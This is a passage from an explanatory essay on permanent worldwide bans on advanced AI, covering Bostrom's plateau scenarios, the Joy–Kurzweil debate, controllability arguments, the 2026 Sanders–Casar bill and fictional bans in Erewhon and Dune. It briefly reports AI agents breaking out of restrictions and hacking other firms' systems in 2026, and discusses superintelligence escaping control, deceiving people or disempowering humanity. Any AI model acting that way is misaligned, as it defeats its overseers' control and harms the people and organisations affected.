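# Giving up advanced AI for good: permanent worldwide bans and the long-term future

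## What would it mean to give up advanced AI for good?

Relinquishment is a decision not to develop a technology that people could develop. For advanced artificial intelligence (AI), it would mean that humanity agrees never to build machines that out-think it, even though it could, and keeps to that agreement in every country for as long as people exist. A five-year moratorium or a ban in Europe alone would not qualify. The idea belongs in the study of the long-term future because it is one of the few ways technology might stop advancing while human life continues.

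### The machines in question

AI is a loose name for computer systems that do things people need intelligence to do, such as translating a letter or writing a program. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches humans across nearly all cognitive tasks, though researchers set different thresholds for it. *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report by Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), defines it as a system at the level of the median human on most cognitive tasks. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) requires the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, which a tester would check with the same batteries of tests that psychologists give to people.

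Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. A program that beats everyone at Go does not qualify, because it can do nothing else. Some writers use a stricter definition. Genewein and colleagues require a superintelligence to outdo tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who have spent ten years on a single problem. These differences matter little for the philosophical questions, but a treaty would have to choose one threshold.

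As of late 2026, the strongest AI systems outperform human experts at some tasks and fall short of an ordinary employee at others. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) credits the company's newest models with solving two open problems in the physics of black holes and with putting the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into computer-checkable form in 30 hours. The research group Epoch AI gave leading models some of its staff's regular tasks, such as graphic design and planning research projects, and the best two scored 65% on average, according to Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) in *We tried to automate Epoch*. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that two newer models also fell short of Epoch's standard for an employee. Ethan Mollick, a business professor who writes about AI, calls Fable 5.2 "almost" AGI, or "jagged AGI",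 according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*. Nobody has built superintelligence, so a ban on it would still be preventive.

### Pause, conditional ban, permanent ban

People who want to stop AI development want at least three different things, which are easiest to tell apart by asking what would end the ban. The treaty clauses below are invented.

A pause is a halt to development for a stated or expected period. A date ends it:

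> No Party shall train an AI system more capable than those in public use on 1 January 2027 until 1 January 2032.

When the five years end, the Parties may resume developing advanced AI, whether or not anyone has learned how to do it safely.

A conditional ban is a prohibition that the Parties mean to lift once stated conditions hold. A finding ends it:

> No Party shall build superintelligence, or let anyone under its jurisdiction build it, until three-quarters of the Scientific Council certify that people can build it safely and keep it under control.

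Such a ban might last three years or three thousand, depending on when, if ever, the council gets its evidence. Most current campaigns ask for this much or less. The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, which has more than 71,000 signatures, calls for a prohibition "not lifted before there is" broad scientific consensus on safety and control, along with strong public buy-in. Strictly, that wording sets minimum conditions for lifting the ban and doesn't require anyone to lift it once they are met. The natural reading is still that the ban is meant to be temporary, which is how the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz describes it in the headline *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*.

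A permanent ban is a prohibition with no condition under which anyone means to lift it:

> No Party shall build superintelligence or let anyone under its jurisdiction build it. This article does not expire. No Party may withdraw from it, and no later conference may amend it.

Under this clause, the ban would remain even if there were a perfect proof that superintelligence was safe. This makes a permanent ban more than a stricter version of a conditional one, because it needs a different justification. People who support a conditional ban only because they fear superintelligence would kill everyone would have no reason to keep supporting it once it was shown to be safe. To support a permanent ban, they must either think that no evidence could ever settle that fear or have another objection that applies even to safe superintelligence.

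"Permanent" here describes how long the drafters intend a ban to last, which may not be how long it does last. A permanent ban can collapse in its fortieth year, and a five-year pause that governments keep renewing could, in principle, outlast it by millennia. Discussing how the world actually ends up therefore requires separate terms for outcomes.

### Four futures

In *The Future of Humanity* (2009), the philosopher Nick Bostrom sorted humanity's long-run possibilities into four groups.

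In the extinction family, humanity dies out and leaves no successor. In recurrent collapse, civilization falls and recovers indefinitely. In a plateau, civilization survives, but technology permanently levels off far below what is physically possible. In the last family, posthumanity, technology radically changes basic features of human life. Bostrom gives deliberately rough markers for this condition, any one of which is enough, such as a population above a trillion, a life expectancy above 500 years, or psychological suffering becoming rare. People with unaltered genes and ordinary bodies would be living in a posthuman condition if machines transformed the economy thoroughly enough.

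Permanent relinquishment belongs to the plateau family, but a world that gave up AI forever would plateau only if it also gave up, or failed at, the other routes to a posthuman condition. Biologists might bring about that condition without superintelligent machines. Bostrom notes that a person who kept the death rate of a 20-year-old would live for about a thousand years, twice the lifespan he uses as a marker of a posthuman condition.

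A second complication comes from what Bostrom calls the Technological Completion Conjecture. It holds that unless scientific and technological efforts effectively cease, people will eventually obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could give them. He compares research to pouring sand into a box. Where the sand is poured decides which corner fills first, but with enough pouring the whole box fills. If a treaty banned AI research but not neuroscience or chipmaking, work in those fields would continue, and on this reasoning general advances would eventually make the forbidden step so easy that a tiny effort would be enough to take it. Bostrom does not insist that the conjecture is strictly true, and he notes that obtaining a capability does not mean using it. Still, if it is even roughly right, a narrow ban gets harder to keep with every advance in the fields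 around it.

### Why technology might stop

Bostrom describes two versions of the plateau. In one, technology freezes at about today's level. He finds that implausible as a forecast, since it would mean that humanity reached its final condition just when change was fastest. He estimated that if growth continued at the rate of the previous half century, the world would be almost 50 times richer in 2100 than in 2007. In the other version, technology advances well past the present level but levels off before it transforms the human condition. He considers three possible causes for this.

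Bostrom says the laws of nature appear to allow a posthuman condition, and he sees no fundamental obstacle to the technologies needed to reach it.

Difficulty could stop technological progress for good only if nobody could break the problem into manageable steps. A long series of manageable steps would only delay progress, and over 10,000 years a delay hardly matters. For the difficulty to be insuperable, every route would have to depend on some enormously complex system that tolerates no errors, and that engineers could neither develop by trial and error nor assemble from separately tested parts. This idea has some support. The sociologist Charles Perrow argued that safety mechanisms in complex systems often backfire, because they add complexity and with it new ways to fail. The computer scientist Jaron Lanier thought that software had already run into a barrier of this sort. But biotechnology,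 nanotechnology (engineering at the scale of molecules) and any other route to the same capabilities would each need a barrier too, and Bostrom thinks that unlikely.

Progress in AI since he wrote has mostly supported him. Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective compute, which combines better chips, more spending and more efficient algorithms, grows about tenfold a year (1.5 × 2.5 × 3 is a little over 11, and they round down). They attribute the gains in algorithms largely to many small changes that add up, which would not be possible if the difficulty were indivisible. They also think AI is unlikely to level off at or near human intelligence, since developers can copy a digital system exactly, run it faster on better hardware and pool what its copies learn. None of this is proof, and they allow that current methods may reach their limits by the end of the decade. They also allow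 that diminishing returns could set a ceiling somewhere above the human level, but that would be too late to prevent the AI that a ban is meant to prevent.

The remaining possibility is that humanity will "decide" not to go further. Bostrom puts the word in quotation marks because institutions or attitudes could block development without anyone planning it.

### What a chosen plateau needs

Bostrom lists four difficulties that any explanation by choice has to overcome. Turned around, they are four conditions that a chosen plateau must meet.

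1. Enough people must be unwilling to go on. Technological innovation looks at present like an inexorable process, and the aversion has to be strong enough to stop it. Take a country where most voters tell pollsters that they distrust AI, while its hospitals, banks and army buy more of it every year. That country has not met the condition.
2. The decision must reach the whole world, so that no country and no underground movement can continue the research. If 190 governments comply and one runs a laboratory inside a mountain, the technology arrives anyway.
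3. The decision must stay in force, and Bostrom means for tens of thousands of years and beyond. A ban that held for 5,000 years, about as long as recorded history, and then lapsed in one reckless decade would have been a very long delay.
4. Whatever brings all this about must not itself end the human condition. Imagine a world government that fits every newborn with an implant to remove any wish to build thinking machines. The ban would hold, but the people living under it would no longer be in anything like the human condition.

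The fourth condition, about causes, serves a different purpose from the others. A ban that relied on mind control could still keep superintelligence out of the world, so anyone who cares only about that can ignore this condition. It matters to people who want a ban in order to keep human life recognizably human, presumably a good share of those who would want a permanent one.

Bostrom judged plateaus relatively unlikely, especially over longer periods, but gave them "a bit more staying power" than recurrent collapse. Simple arithmetic shows why. If each cycle of collapse and recovery has a 10% chance of breaking the pattern, through either human extinction or a breakthrough to a posthuman condition, the chance that the pattern survives 50 cycles is 0.9^50, or about half of one percent, and it keeps shrinking toward zero. The pattern can last forever only if the chance of a break falls fast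 enough from one cycle to the next. If that chance started at 10% and halved each time, the pattern would have roughly a four in five chance of never ending, but it is hard to see what would make repeated catastrophes safer in this way. A plateau can avoid such repeated upheaval, as in Bostrom's example of a very stable political system that has greatly increased powers of surveillance and population control and, for one reason or another, maintains the status quo.

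That example is in tension with his own fourth condition, and he does not resolve the tension. He says there that two things might be posthuman in themselves, mind control and a worldwide surveillance system that steers human development along a fixed path. The version of the plateau most likely to last may therefore not be a plateau by his definition.

The term "existential catastrophe" bears on whether such a future would be bad. It means human extinction, or the permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. A nuclear war would not be an existential catastrophe if civilization eventually recovered, however many people it killed.

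A civilization is technologically mature when it has, or could quickly get, nearly all the capabilities that physics allows. A civilization on a plateau never reaches this point, though its people might live in comfort for a million years.

Whether stopping short of maturity counts as a loss of potential depends on what one thinks the potential was for. Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, classed a permanent failure to reach posthumanity as an existential disaster, even if human life went on. In the 2009 paper, though, he wrote of the potential for "desirable" development, and he declined to call the growth of technology "progress" because more capability need not make things better. Someone who believes that the best human lives don't need superintelligence could accept his definition and deny that a plateau meets it.

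## Who has proposed a permanent ban, and do they mean for ever?

Few people have proposed banning advanced AI forever. Bill Joy's 2000 essay, the best-known early call for relinquishment, gave no date or condition for lifting a ban. In September 2026, two members of the US Congress introduced a bill that they say would ban superintelligence permanently. But most of the reasons Joy and the lawmakers gave would justify a ban only while nobody knows how to control the technology.

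### Joy's essay

Joy was co-founder and chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems. In *Why the future doesn't need us* (Joy, 2000), he wrote that his alarm began in a hotel bar in 1998, where he heard the inventor Ray Kurzweil argue that people would become robots or fuse with them. Kurzweil gave him part of a forthcoming book. The passage that troubled Joy most turned out to be by Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, whose bombs had killed three people.

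Joy thought Kaczynski criminally insane but saw some merit in his reasoning. Kaczynski imagined machines that do everything better than people. People might let the machines make more and more decisions, because the machines decide better, until switching them off would amount to suicide. Or a small elite might keep control of the machines and no longer need anyone else's work. That elite could kill everybody else if it were ruthless. If it were kind, it would feed people, find them hobbies and treat the dissatisfied, and they would live like domestic animals. Better engineering would not help in the elite's case, because its machines work as intended.

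Joy's argument centred on self-replication. A bomb explodes once, but a robot, an engineered microbe or a microscopic machine might copy itself. Nuclear weapons had required rare materials and guarded information, but Joy expected the new technologies to let small groups cause mass destruction with knowledge alone. He thought that by 2030 computers would be a million times as powerful as the personal computers of 2000, which might be enough for an intelligent robot.

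He considered two alternatives before settling on relinquishment. One was to leave Earth. If Kurzweil and the roboticist Hans Moravec were right about the pace of change, people might have to leave by the middle of this century, and most would stay behind. Those who left might take the danger with them, since a colony on Mars could build the same robots.

The other was to build shields. The engineer Eric Drexler had proposed a sort of immune system for the biosphere, made of tiny machines that would hunt down dangerous replicators. Joy objected that it could develop an autoimmune disorder and attack the biosphere itself. He also objected to defences against robots and engineered organisms, arguing that they could not be ready in time and that developing them would be at least as dangerous as what they were meant to stop. Of these objections, only the one about timing could stop applying later.

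That left relinquishment, which for Joy meant limiting the pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge, though he never listed them. He didn't want to end all genetic engineering, since he thought rice with built-in vitamin A was probably a good thing if its makers took care, but he didn't say which robotics research would have to stop.

Joy took the treaty against biological weapons as his model for verification. He said inspection would be needed on an unprecedented scale because companies were developing these technologies for ordinary markets. Inspectors would need to examine computer networks as well as buildings, and firms would need new protection for their trade secrets before they would let anyone in. Scientists would adopt a code like the Hippocratic oath and report violations even at great personal sacrifice. Joy admitted that people would lose some privacy and freedom of action. He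 also saw that verification gets harder the more the forbidden work resembles permitted work, which is a serious problem for AI.

His proposal was open-ended, and he seems not to have decided whether it was permanent. He wrote that some knowledge is "best forgone", and he feared that people who moved their minds into machines would lose their humanity, a worry that no safety test would settle. But he also thought that people would be better able to work out what to give up if they could agree, as a species, on what they wanted.

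### Kurzweil and More reply

Kurzweil shared much of Joy's concern, and often defended him against people who thought such technologies were impossible. But in *Promise and Peril*, Kurzweil (2000) objected to how much Joy wanted to give up. He argued that no one could abandon a field like nanotechnology, because miniaturization was heading there in countless projects with different aims. Any company or country that stopped would be committing economic suicide. He also argued that a ban would drive the work underground, leave the expertise to the least responsible people, such as terrorists, and mean telling millions of people with cancer that research on their treatments was over.

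Kurzweil's objection that a ban would drive work underground is strong for biology, where a small laboratory may be enough, but weaker for AI so far. He and Joy both expected dangerous work to need little equipment, but training the strongest models has taken large data centres full of specialised chips, which are hard to hide. Cheaper chips and better methods could change that, so the objection may be strong against a thousand-year ban even if it is weak against a ten-year one.

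His economic argument applies only in a competitive environment, as he says himself. A country that stops alone falls behind, but if every country stops and can check on the others, none falls behind. Countries would still be tempted to cheat, and might be even more tempted than before, because a lone cheat would have no rivals. That is a reason to want a worldwide ban with good inspection, but it doesn't show that a ban is impossible.

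A ban on superintelligence alone would still allow AI that reads scans or designs drugs, so people would lose only the benefits that require a superintelligence, a smaller loss than the one Kurzweil described. Max More, a philosopher and early leader of transhumanism (the movement for overcoming human biological limits through technology), argued in *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future* (2000) that relinquishment was unworkable. He also thought it morally wrong, because people would go on suffering and dying from conditions that the abandoned research might have cured.

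The strength of this objection depends on how long the ban lasts. About 60 million people die each year, out of roughly 8 billion alive. Suppose, very generously, that superintelligence would end death, and that building it today carried a 10% chance of killing everyone. The expected toll of building it would be 800 million lives, or about 13 years of ordinary deaths. On these figures, waiting ten years would be worth it if the wait removed the danger, but waiting a century would not. This calculation leaves out people not yet born. Human extinction would prevent all of their lives, so anyone who counts them should accept a much longer wait. But under a permanent ban the benefits never come, so a supporter has to argue that they would not justify even the lowest risk we could achieve.

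Kurzweil later wrote in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) that broad relinquishment would take a totalitarian government. Whether a ban on AI would need one depends on how many places inspectors have to watch. Checking a few hundred data centres is ordinary regulation, but checking every home computer would take a police state. Kurzweil's own programme also included regulatory oversight and computer-assisted police surveillance. He and Joy both expected people to give up some privacy, but disagreed about how much and for what.

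Kurzweil did accept what he called "fine-grained" relinquishment. His example was a guideline from the Foresight Institute, which Drexler had founded, that nanotechnologists should not build anything that could replicate itself in a natural environment. A ban on superintelligence would likewise forbid one dangerous product and leave the rest of the field alone, but it is harder to define what the ban covers. An engineer can tell from a design whether a tiny machine carries the code for copying itself. AI developers get more capable systems largely by enlarging and improving existing ones, and no part of the design shows when a permitted system has become a forbidden one. Kurzweil quoted Kaczynski, with approval, on how hard it is to separate the good parts of modern technology from the bad. Bostrom's picture of sand filling every corner of a box leads to much the same worry.

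He also took some comfort from computer viruses, because he reckoned the harm they did was less than a thousandth of the benefit from computers and networks. Defenders had learned to cope with viruses, but only through thousands of infections that did little lasting damage. People might not get a second try if a superintelligence escaped human control.

### Why never, and not just not yet?

Someone could reject all of Kurzweil's objections and still want to lift the ban once superintelligence was safe. There are three main arguments for making the ban permanent.

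The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy argued in *On Controllability of Artificial Intelligence* (2020) that people will never be able to fully control a superintelligence. He gives the example of a passenger who tells a self-driving car to stop. A car that obeys literally stops in the middle of the motorway. A car with some judgement pulls over when it is safe. A car that infers the reason for the order drives on to the next rest stop, and one that acts on its own judgement of what is best takes the passenger to the gym without waiting for an order. The passenger has less control the more the car relies on its own judgement, but a car without judgement is dangerous. Yampolskiy thinks no arrangement gives people complete control and complete safety at once.

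*Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (2021), by Manuel Alfonseca and colleagues, also gives a mathematical argument that no checker can correctly determine, for every program, whether running it would harm people. For a harmless program, one could write a new program that runs it in isolation and then does something harmful if it ever finishes. The new program is harmful exactly when the old one finishes, so a perfect checker could determine whether any program ever finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can do that.

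The proof is sound, but it only rules out a method that works for every possible program. Engineers can still prove that a particular program has a particular property, and they can refuse to run anything they can't verify. Nobody knows whether people could build a superintelligence that can be verified this way, or write "does no harm" as a property that a proof could cover. That is a good reason to doubt any early announcement of success, but it doesn't show that success is impossible.

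If Yampolskiy is right, a conditional ban would protect people as well as a permanent one, because the evidence needed to lift it would never arrive, and if he is wrong, it would leave them free to change their minds. The case for a permanent ban therefore has to be that the people who judge the evidence might get it wrong. Suppose a scientific council reviews the question every ten years, with a 1% chance each time of approving an uncontrollable machine. Over 1,000 years, or 100 reviews, the chance of at least one such mistake is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%.

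I take this to be the best argument for "never" that rests on danger alone.

It is still not decisive, because a society that misjudges the evidence can repeal a permanent ban too. A permanent ban does remove the regular hearing at which developers could make their case, but a conditional ban could get some of the same benefit by holding reviews rarely and requiring near-unanimity.

**People should not be superseded, even safely.** This concern underlies Joy's fear of losing our humanity and Kaczynski's picture of an elite keeping other people like well-treated domestic animals. The physicist Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, raises both this concern and the danger of AI in *Keep the Future Human* (2025). He wants to "close the gates" to AI that is at once highly autonomous, general and intelligent, partly through hard limits on computing power, and to build AI tools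 that people control instead.

A conditional ban can accommodate this objection if public consent is one of the conditions. People who don't want to be superseded can withhold their consent, and so can their grandchildren. A ban that no one may ever lift would take that decision away from the grandchildren, and building superintelligence might do so more thoroughly. The conditional ban therefore seems the fairest of the three to later generations.

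Some supporters of a permanent ban would answer that they don't trust consent. Companies can sway people through advertising, and people who have grown up with ever more capable machines may no longer see what their great-grandparents wanted to protect. The main disagreement is over whether that would be corruption or an honest change of mind. People have a reason to support a permanent ban if they think human primacy matters whatever people come to prefer, but not if they think it matters because people value it.

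**A ban based on taboo may last where one based on weighing risks and benefits would not.** The neuroscientist and writer Erik Hoel made this kind of case in *We need a Butlerian Jihad against AI* (2021), whose title comes from the war on thinking machines in Frank Herbert's *Dune* novels. Hoel proposed that people view AI research as most of them already view breeding human–animal hybrids. Most people who recoil from such hybrids think it would be wrong to make one, so a safety study or better safeguards would not answer their objection.

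A taboo has a practical advantage over a condition because it sets no test for companies to pass. Once a treaty sets a test, companies have a reason to spend money on passing it, or on seeming to, and research into controlling very capable AI may help people build it. But taboos also outlast good reasons for them. Many people once condemned in vitro fertilisation as unnatural, and it has since given millions of couples children. Under a conditional ban, people could keep the taboo for as long as they shared it and drop it if it came to look like a prejudice. Hoel's side sees that flexibility as the weakness, because agreeing to re-examine a taboo on a schedule means hardly treating it as a taboo.

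### Current proposals

Most current proposals, including the *Statement on Superintelligence* of October 2025, call for a delay rather than a permanent ban. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, would postpone superintelligence until safeguards exist, potentially for decades. Andrea Miotti, founder of the campaign group ControlAI, and colleagues proposed a 20-year ban in *A Narrow Path* (2024).

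The clearest exception is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent, and Representative Greg Casar, a Democrat, introduced on 23 September 2026. It would "permanently ban" superintelligence and "temporarily pause" other advanced AI, according to Sanders's office (*Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*). Cappelletti (2026) also described the ban as permanent in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*.

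In *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, their summary of the bill, Sanders and Casar say when the pause would end but not when the ban would. A new cabinet-level agency would enforce both and supervise the destruction of any superintelligence it found. People who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years, which the sponsors compare to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Companies would face a "corporate death penalty". The United States would also seek agreements to stop superintelligence everywhere else.

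Stan (2026) reported in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* that the pause would apply to systems trained with at least 10^25 computing operations. Outside researchers estimate that OpenAI passed that figure with GPT-4, released in 2023. The pause would end once the new department was staffed and had set clear rules. Companies would then need a charter from it to build or sell advanced AI.

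| Proposal | What it would stop | For how long | What would lift it | Who would enforce it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joy, 2000 | Dangerous work in genetics, nanotechnology and robotics | No term given | Nothing named | Inspectors, and scientists who report violations |
| *Statement on Superintelligence*, 2025 | Development of superintelligence | At least until its conditions hold | Broad scientific consensus on safety and control, plus strong public support | Nobody named |
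| Sanders and Casar, 2026: the ban | Development and deployment of superintelligence | Permanently | Nothing named in the sponsors' summary | A new federal agency |
| Sanders and Casar, 2026: the pause | Development of other advanced AI | Temporarily | A working agency with clear safety rules | The same agency |

The sponsors define superintelligence more broadly than usual, as AI that can "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. This includes AGI, a system that only matches people. On a generous reading of "broad range", the strongest models of late 2026 might already qualify. Stan describes the bill's wording more narrowly, as covering a system that beats human performance in most domains or tasks. A second part of the definition covers any AI able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity.

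Casar also pointed to a ban on systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). These include the ability to deceive humans, modify their own functions or help design weapons of mass destruction. If regulators read that list strictly, they might have to forbid some systems already in use, which would make the ban much wider than its name suggests.

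The word "permanent" has limited legal effect in an ordinary American statute, because any later Congress can change the law. In an earlier bill, from March 2026, Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez proposed a moratorium on new AI data centres that would last until Congress passed a law to protect the public and expressly end the moratorium, as the Washington Examiner reported in *Bernie Sanders and AOC announce bill placing moratorium on AI data centers*. A later Congress could also end the "permanent" ban by passing a law. The main difference is that the moratorium's sponsors specified what that law should do.

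In a draft of the data-centre bill, the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders (2026) quoted the *Statement on Superintelligence*, including its conditions for lifting a prohibition. Six months later Sanders asked for a permanent ban. He may have changed his mind, but the reasons he and Casar gave in September were mostly about control. Sanders wanted to ban systems "that humanity cannot fully control". The journalist Zev Shalev reported that Casar wanted to make sure people never build machines they cannot shut down. These reasons would not apply to a superintelligence that people could control and shut down, and neither sponsor argues that such a system is impossible.

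Their supporters in the industry are no more definite about whether a ban should be permanent. Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind speaking personally, told reporters that a ban would be a positive change "for the foreseeable future". Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, said that superintelligence could go extremely right or extremely wrong and that people shouldn't gamble on it, which is a reason to wait until the odds improve.

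Britain has a bill too. Perrigo (2026) reported in *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* that lawmakers in both countries were seeking a ban. The British bill comes from the Labour MP Alex Sobel, and the government has refused to back it. Backbench bills seldom become law without the government's support.

### Is there enough unwillingness?

The first of Bostrom's four conditions for a chosen plateau is that enough people be unwilling to go on. In a survey of 2,000 American adults that the Future of Life Institute published in October 2025, 64% said that superhuman AI should not be developed until it is proven safe and controllable, or should never be developed. Only 5% favoured fast development without regulation. But the 64% includes people who only want to wait for proof of safety, and they would stop supporting a ban after a convincing demonstration of it.

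Many people who are uneasy about AI are still willing to use it. In a 2025 Pew Research Center survey, half of American adults were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, and 10% were more excited than concerned. Yet 73% were willing to let AI help them at least a little with everyday activities. People can want this help without wanting a superintelligence, so concern about AI is a poor measure of how many would give up its benefits for good.

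Both surveys predate the 2026 incidents in which AI agents broke out of their restrictions and hacked into other companies' systems, and opposition may well have grown since. Axios, in *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026), took the bill as a sign that Sanders sees an audience for much more aggressive policy. But fear that follows accidents can fade when the accidents stop, and a ban that worked would remove the frightening news that had created support for it.

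Governments are less willing than voters to support a ban. The day before Sanders and Casar introduced their bill, President Donald Trump said that "whoever wins superintelligence wins" and promised to keep the United States ahead of China. Even the Alliance for Secure AI, which campaigns on AI risks, called for "a more measured approach", though it praised the sponsors, Roll Call reported. Cappelletti thought the bill was unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress. If it has not passed when a new Congress begins in January 2027, the sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Trump could also veto the bill if it passed.

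Public opposition to advanced AI may be strong enough, at least in the United States, to support a conditional ban if politicians chose to act on it. There is much less evidence that people would support a permanent one. Most of that evidence comes from one country, and it reflects what people wanted when nobody could offer them a safe superintelligence. A ban lasting 10,000 years would require some 400 generations to keep refusing, including any that had good reason to think the danger was over.

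## What do bans on thinking machines in fiction show?

Some novels depict societies that refuse thinking machines for centuries, and in one case for more than ten thousand years. A novelist has to decide things that the sponsors of a bill can leave out, such as who does the work the machines would have done, and what people ten generations later think the rule is for. But novels can't show how long a real ban would last.

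### Erewhon: a ban by date

In 1863 Samuel Butler, then a sheep farmer in New Zealand, wrote to a Christchurch newspaper that machines were evolving, much as Darwin thought animals did, and might one day supplant people. He worked the idea into his satirical novel *Erewhon* (1872), in which a traveller crosses a mountain range and finds a country that gave up its machines some 500 years earlier.

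A professor's treatise had persuaded the Erewhonians to destroy their more advanced machines, and Butler gives long extracts from it under the title *The Book of the Machines*. The professor argues that nobody looking at the Earth when it was a hot ball of rock would have predicted consciousness, yet it came. Another kind of mind might still appear, and machines are a likely place for it because they are changing so much faster than animals or plants. He fears the speed of this change rather than any existing machine, so he wants the more advanced ones destroyed while people still can, even though he admits that these are harmless in themselves.

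Some of the professor's contemporaries are willing to be superseded. They say the machines will need servants and will treat them kindly, and that most people will accept any arrangement that brings better food and cheaper clothes. The professor answers that the thought of anything surpassing his race horrifies him, but he doesn't try to prove them wrong. Aguirre makes the same objection, to being superseded even safely, a century and a half later. Another opponent, who loses the argument, replies that machines are only detachable limbs, which would make a ban a kind of amputation. He says a spade lengthens the forearm, and a train is a foot that 500 people can own at once.

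The professor cannot say which machines will have dangerous descendants, so he proposes destroying everything invented in the last 300 years, though he would have preferred 500. In the treatise's closing chapter, *The Machines*, the parties settle on 271 years after a long quarrel over a mangle, a device that washerwomen used for pressing laundry. The mangle falls just inside the limit, and they destroy it. Gillott's *Death by Mangle* is a scholarly article about this mangle. A 271-year limit applied in 2026 would allow Thomas Newcomen's steam pump of 1712 but ban everything invented since 1755, including the telephone, the incubator for premature babies and every computer.

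A rule like this destroys far more than the dangerous machines, but it is easy to apply. An inspector only needs to know how old a design is, and nobody has to agree on what makes a machine dangerous. The computing threshold in the Sanders–Casar bill involves a similar tradeoff, since regulators can count operations but the count is only loosely related to danger.

The professor had warned that the change would hurt. Steam power had let the population grow, so taking it away would be like doubling the population without adding any food. In the chapter on the Colleges of Unreason, Butler's traveller hears that what followed was worse, a civil war that reportedly halved the population. The anti-machinists invented several new weapons to win it, then wiped out their opponents, wrecked the complicated machines and burned every treatise on mechanics.

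Erewhon punishes people for being ill, and after the war its law treated inventors as if they had typhus, a grave crime there. By the time the traveller arrives, offences are so rare that the authorities forgive him for carrying a watch and put it in a museum. For about 200 years antiquaries have been digging up broken machines and working out what each one did, as an English scholar might study flint arrowheads. The ban holds because nobody wants the machines, even though scholars, at least, have recovered the knowledge. Erewhon therefore illustrates the gap Bostrom noted between having a capability and using it.

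The ban ends in the sequel, *Erewhon Revisited Twenty Years Later* (1901). The traveller had escaped by balloon, and most Erewhonians, who knew almost nothing of their country's former technology, took his flight for a miracle and founded a religion on it. The king agreed to accept the religion only if the laws against machinery were repealed, because the queen wanted a watch and he expected machines to help develop the country's resources. The ban was therefore repealed to settle a dispute about religion, although nobody had refuted the treatise. The ban had contributed to that dispute by helping to keep people ignorant of technology.

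### Dune: ten thousand years without computers

Frank Herbert's *Dune* (1965) is set in an interstellar empire after the Butlerian Jihad, a crusade against computers, thinking machines and conscious robots. By the dates in Herbert's glossary, the crusade lasted 93 years and ended about 10,300 years before the story begins. Popular Science's *'Dune' tried to warn us against AI* quotes the commandment that the crusade left behind: "Thou shalt not make a machine in the likeness of a human mind."

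Herbert says little about why people revolted. One character explains that people once handed their thinking over to machines, hoping this would set them free, but it only allowed other people with machines to enslave them. In *God Emperor of Dune* (1981), another says that the crusade targeted a machine-like attitude as much as the machines. The familiar story, in which robots enslave humans until the humans rise up, comes from prequels that Herbert's son Brian and Kevin J. Anderson began publishing in 2002, after Herbert's death.

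The two versions support different kinds of ban. If the problem was that machines turned on people, a conditional ban would be enough, because a machine that reliably obeyed would remove the reason for the commandment. Herbert's own version is much closer to a case for a permanent ban. Its problem was that people gave up their own judgement to whoever owned the machines, so an obedient machine would be no better and might be worse.

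In the first Dune novel, the commandment is part of scripture and people believe it, and Herbert describes no inspectors enforcing it. Several powerful groups also owe their position to the ban, since they do the work that computers would otherwise do. Mentats are trained from childhood to calculate and reason like computers. The navigators of the Spacing Guild take a drug called melange, or spice, which lets them see a little way into the future and so steer ships safely between the stars. The Bene Gesserit, a sisterhood, trains its members to control their bodies to an extraordinary degree and has been running a secret breeding programme for many generations.

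Spice comes from one planet, so anyone able to destroy the supply could stop travel between the stars. The hero, Paul Atreides, takes the throne by threatening to do it. A supporter of a ban could easily miss this side effect. Factories can make computers wherever there are parts and skills, but a substitute for them may be scarce, and then whoever controls it gains power over everyone who needs it.

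This society has only partly kept the human condition, which is Bostrom's fourth condition for a chosen plateau. Most people live and die in ways that a medieval peasant would understand, and a Mentat is still recognizably a person with an unusual education. It is harder to say that of the navigator in *Dune Messiah* (1969), who floats in a tank of spice gas and has finned feet and webbed hands, or of the emperor in *God Emperor of Dune*, who has fused with the larvae of giant sandworms and lived for some 3,500 years. The ban has kept people in charge of machines, but it hasn't stopped the people at the top from turning into something else. It may even have encouraged them, because the work that machines can't legally do is still worth doing, and forbidding the machines raises the reward for altering people to do it. A real ban on advanced AI would create some of the same demand for brain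 implants and genetic selection, unless it covered those too.

The ban weakens gradually. According to Herbert's glossary, two industrial planets, Ix and Richese, escaped the crusade's more severe effects. The Ixians keep building and selling devices that come close to what the commandment forbids, and even the God Emperor uses one to record his thoughts. During his reign the Ixians are working on a machine to replace the Guild's navigators, and in *Heretics of Dune* (1984), set about 1,500 years after his death, ships are using it. Herbert never shows anyone repealing the commandment, which by then had lasted roughly 15,000 years in his chronology. It would be hard to name the year it stopped working, because each new device went only slightly further than the last and its buyers had no wish to report it.

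### Safehold: a ban whose reason is lost

David Weber's Safehold novels, which began with *Off Armageddon Reef* in 2007, open with a conditional ban. Aliens who find their targets by signs of advanced technology have destroyed every other human settlement. Eight million survivors flee to a distant planet, where they are supposed to live without industry until the danger passes.

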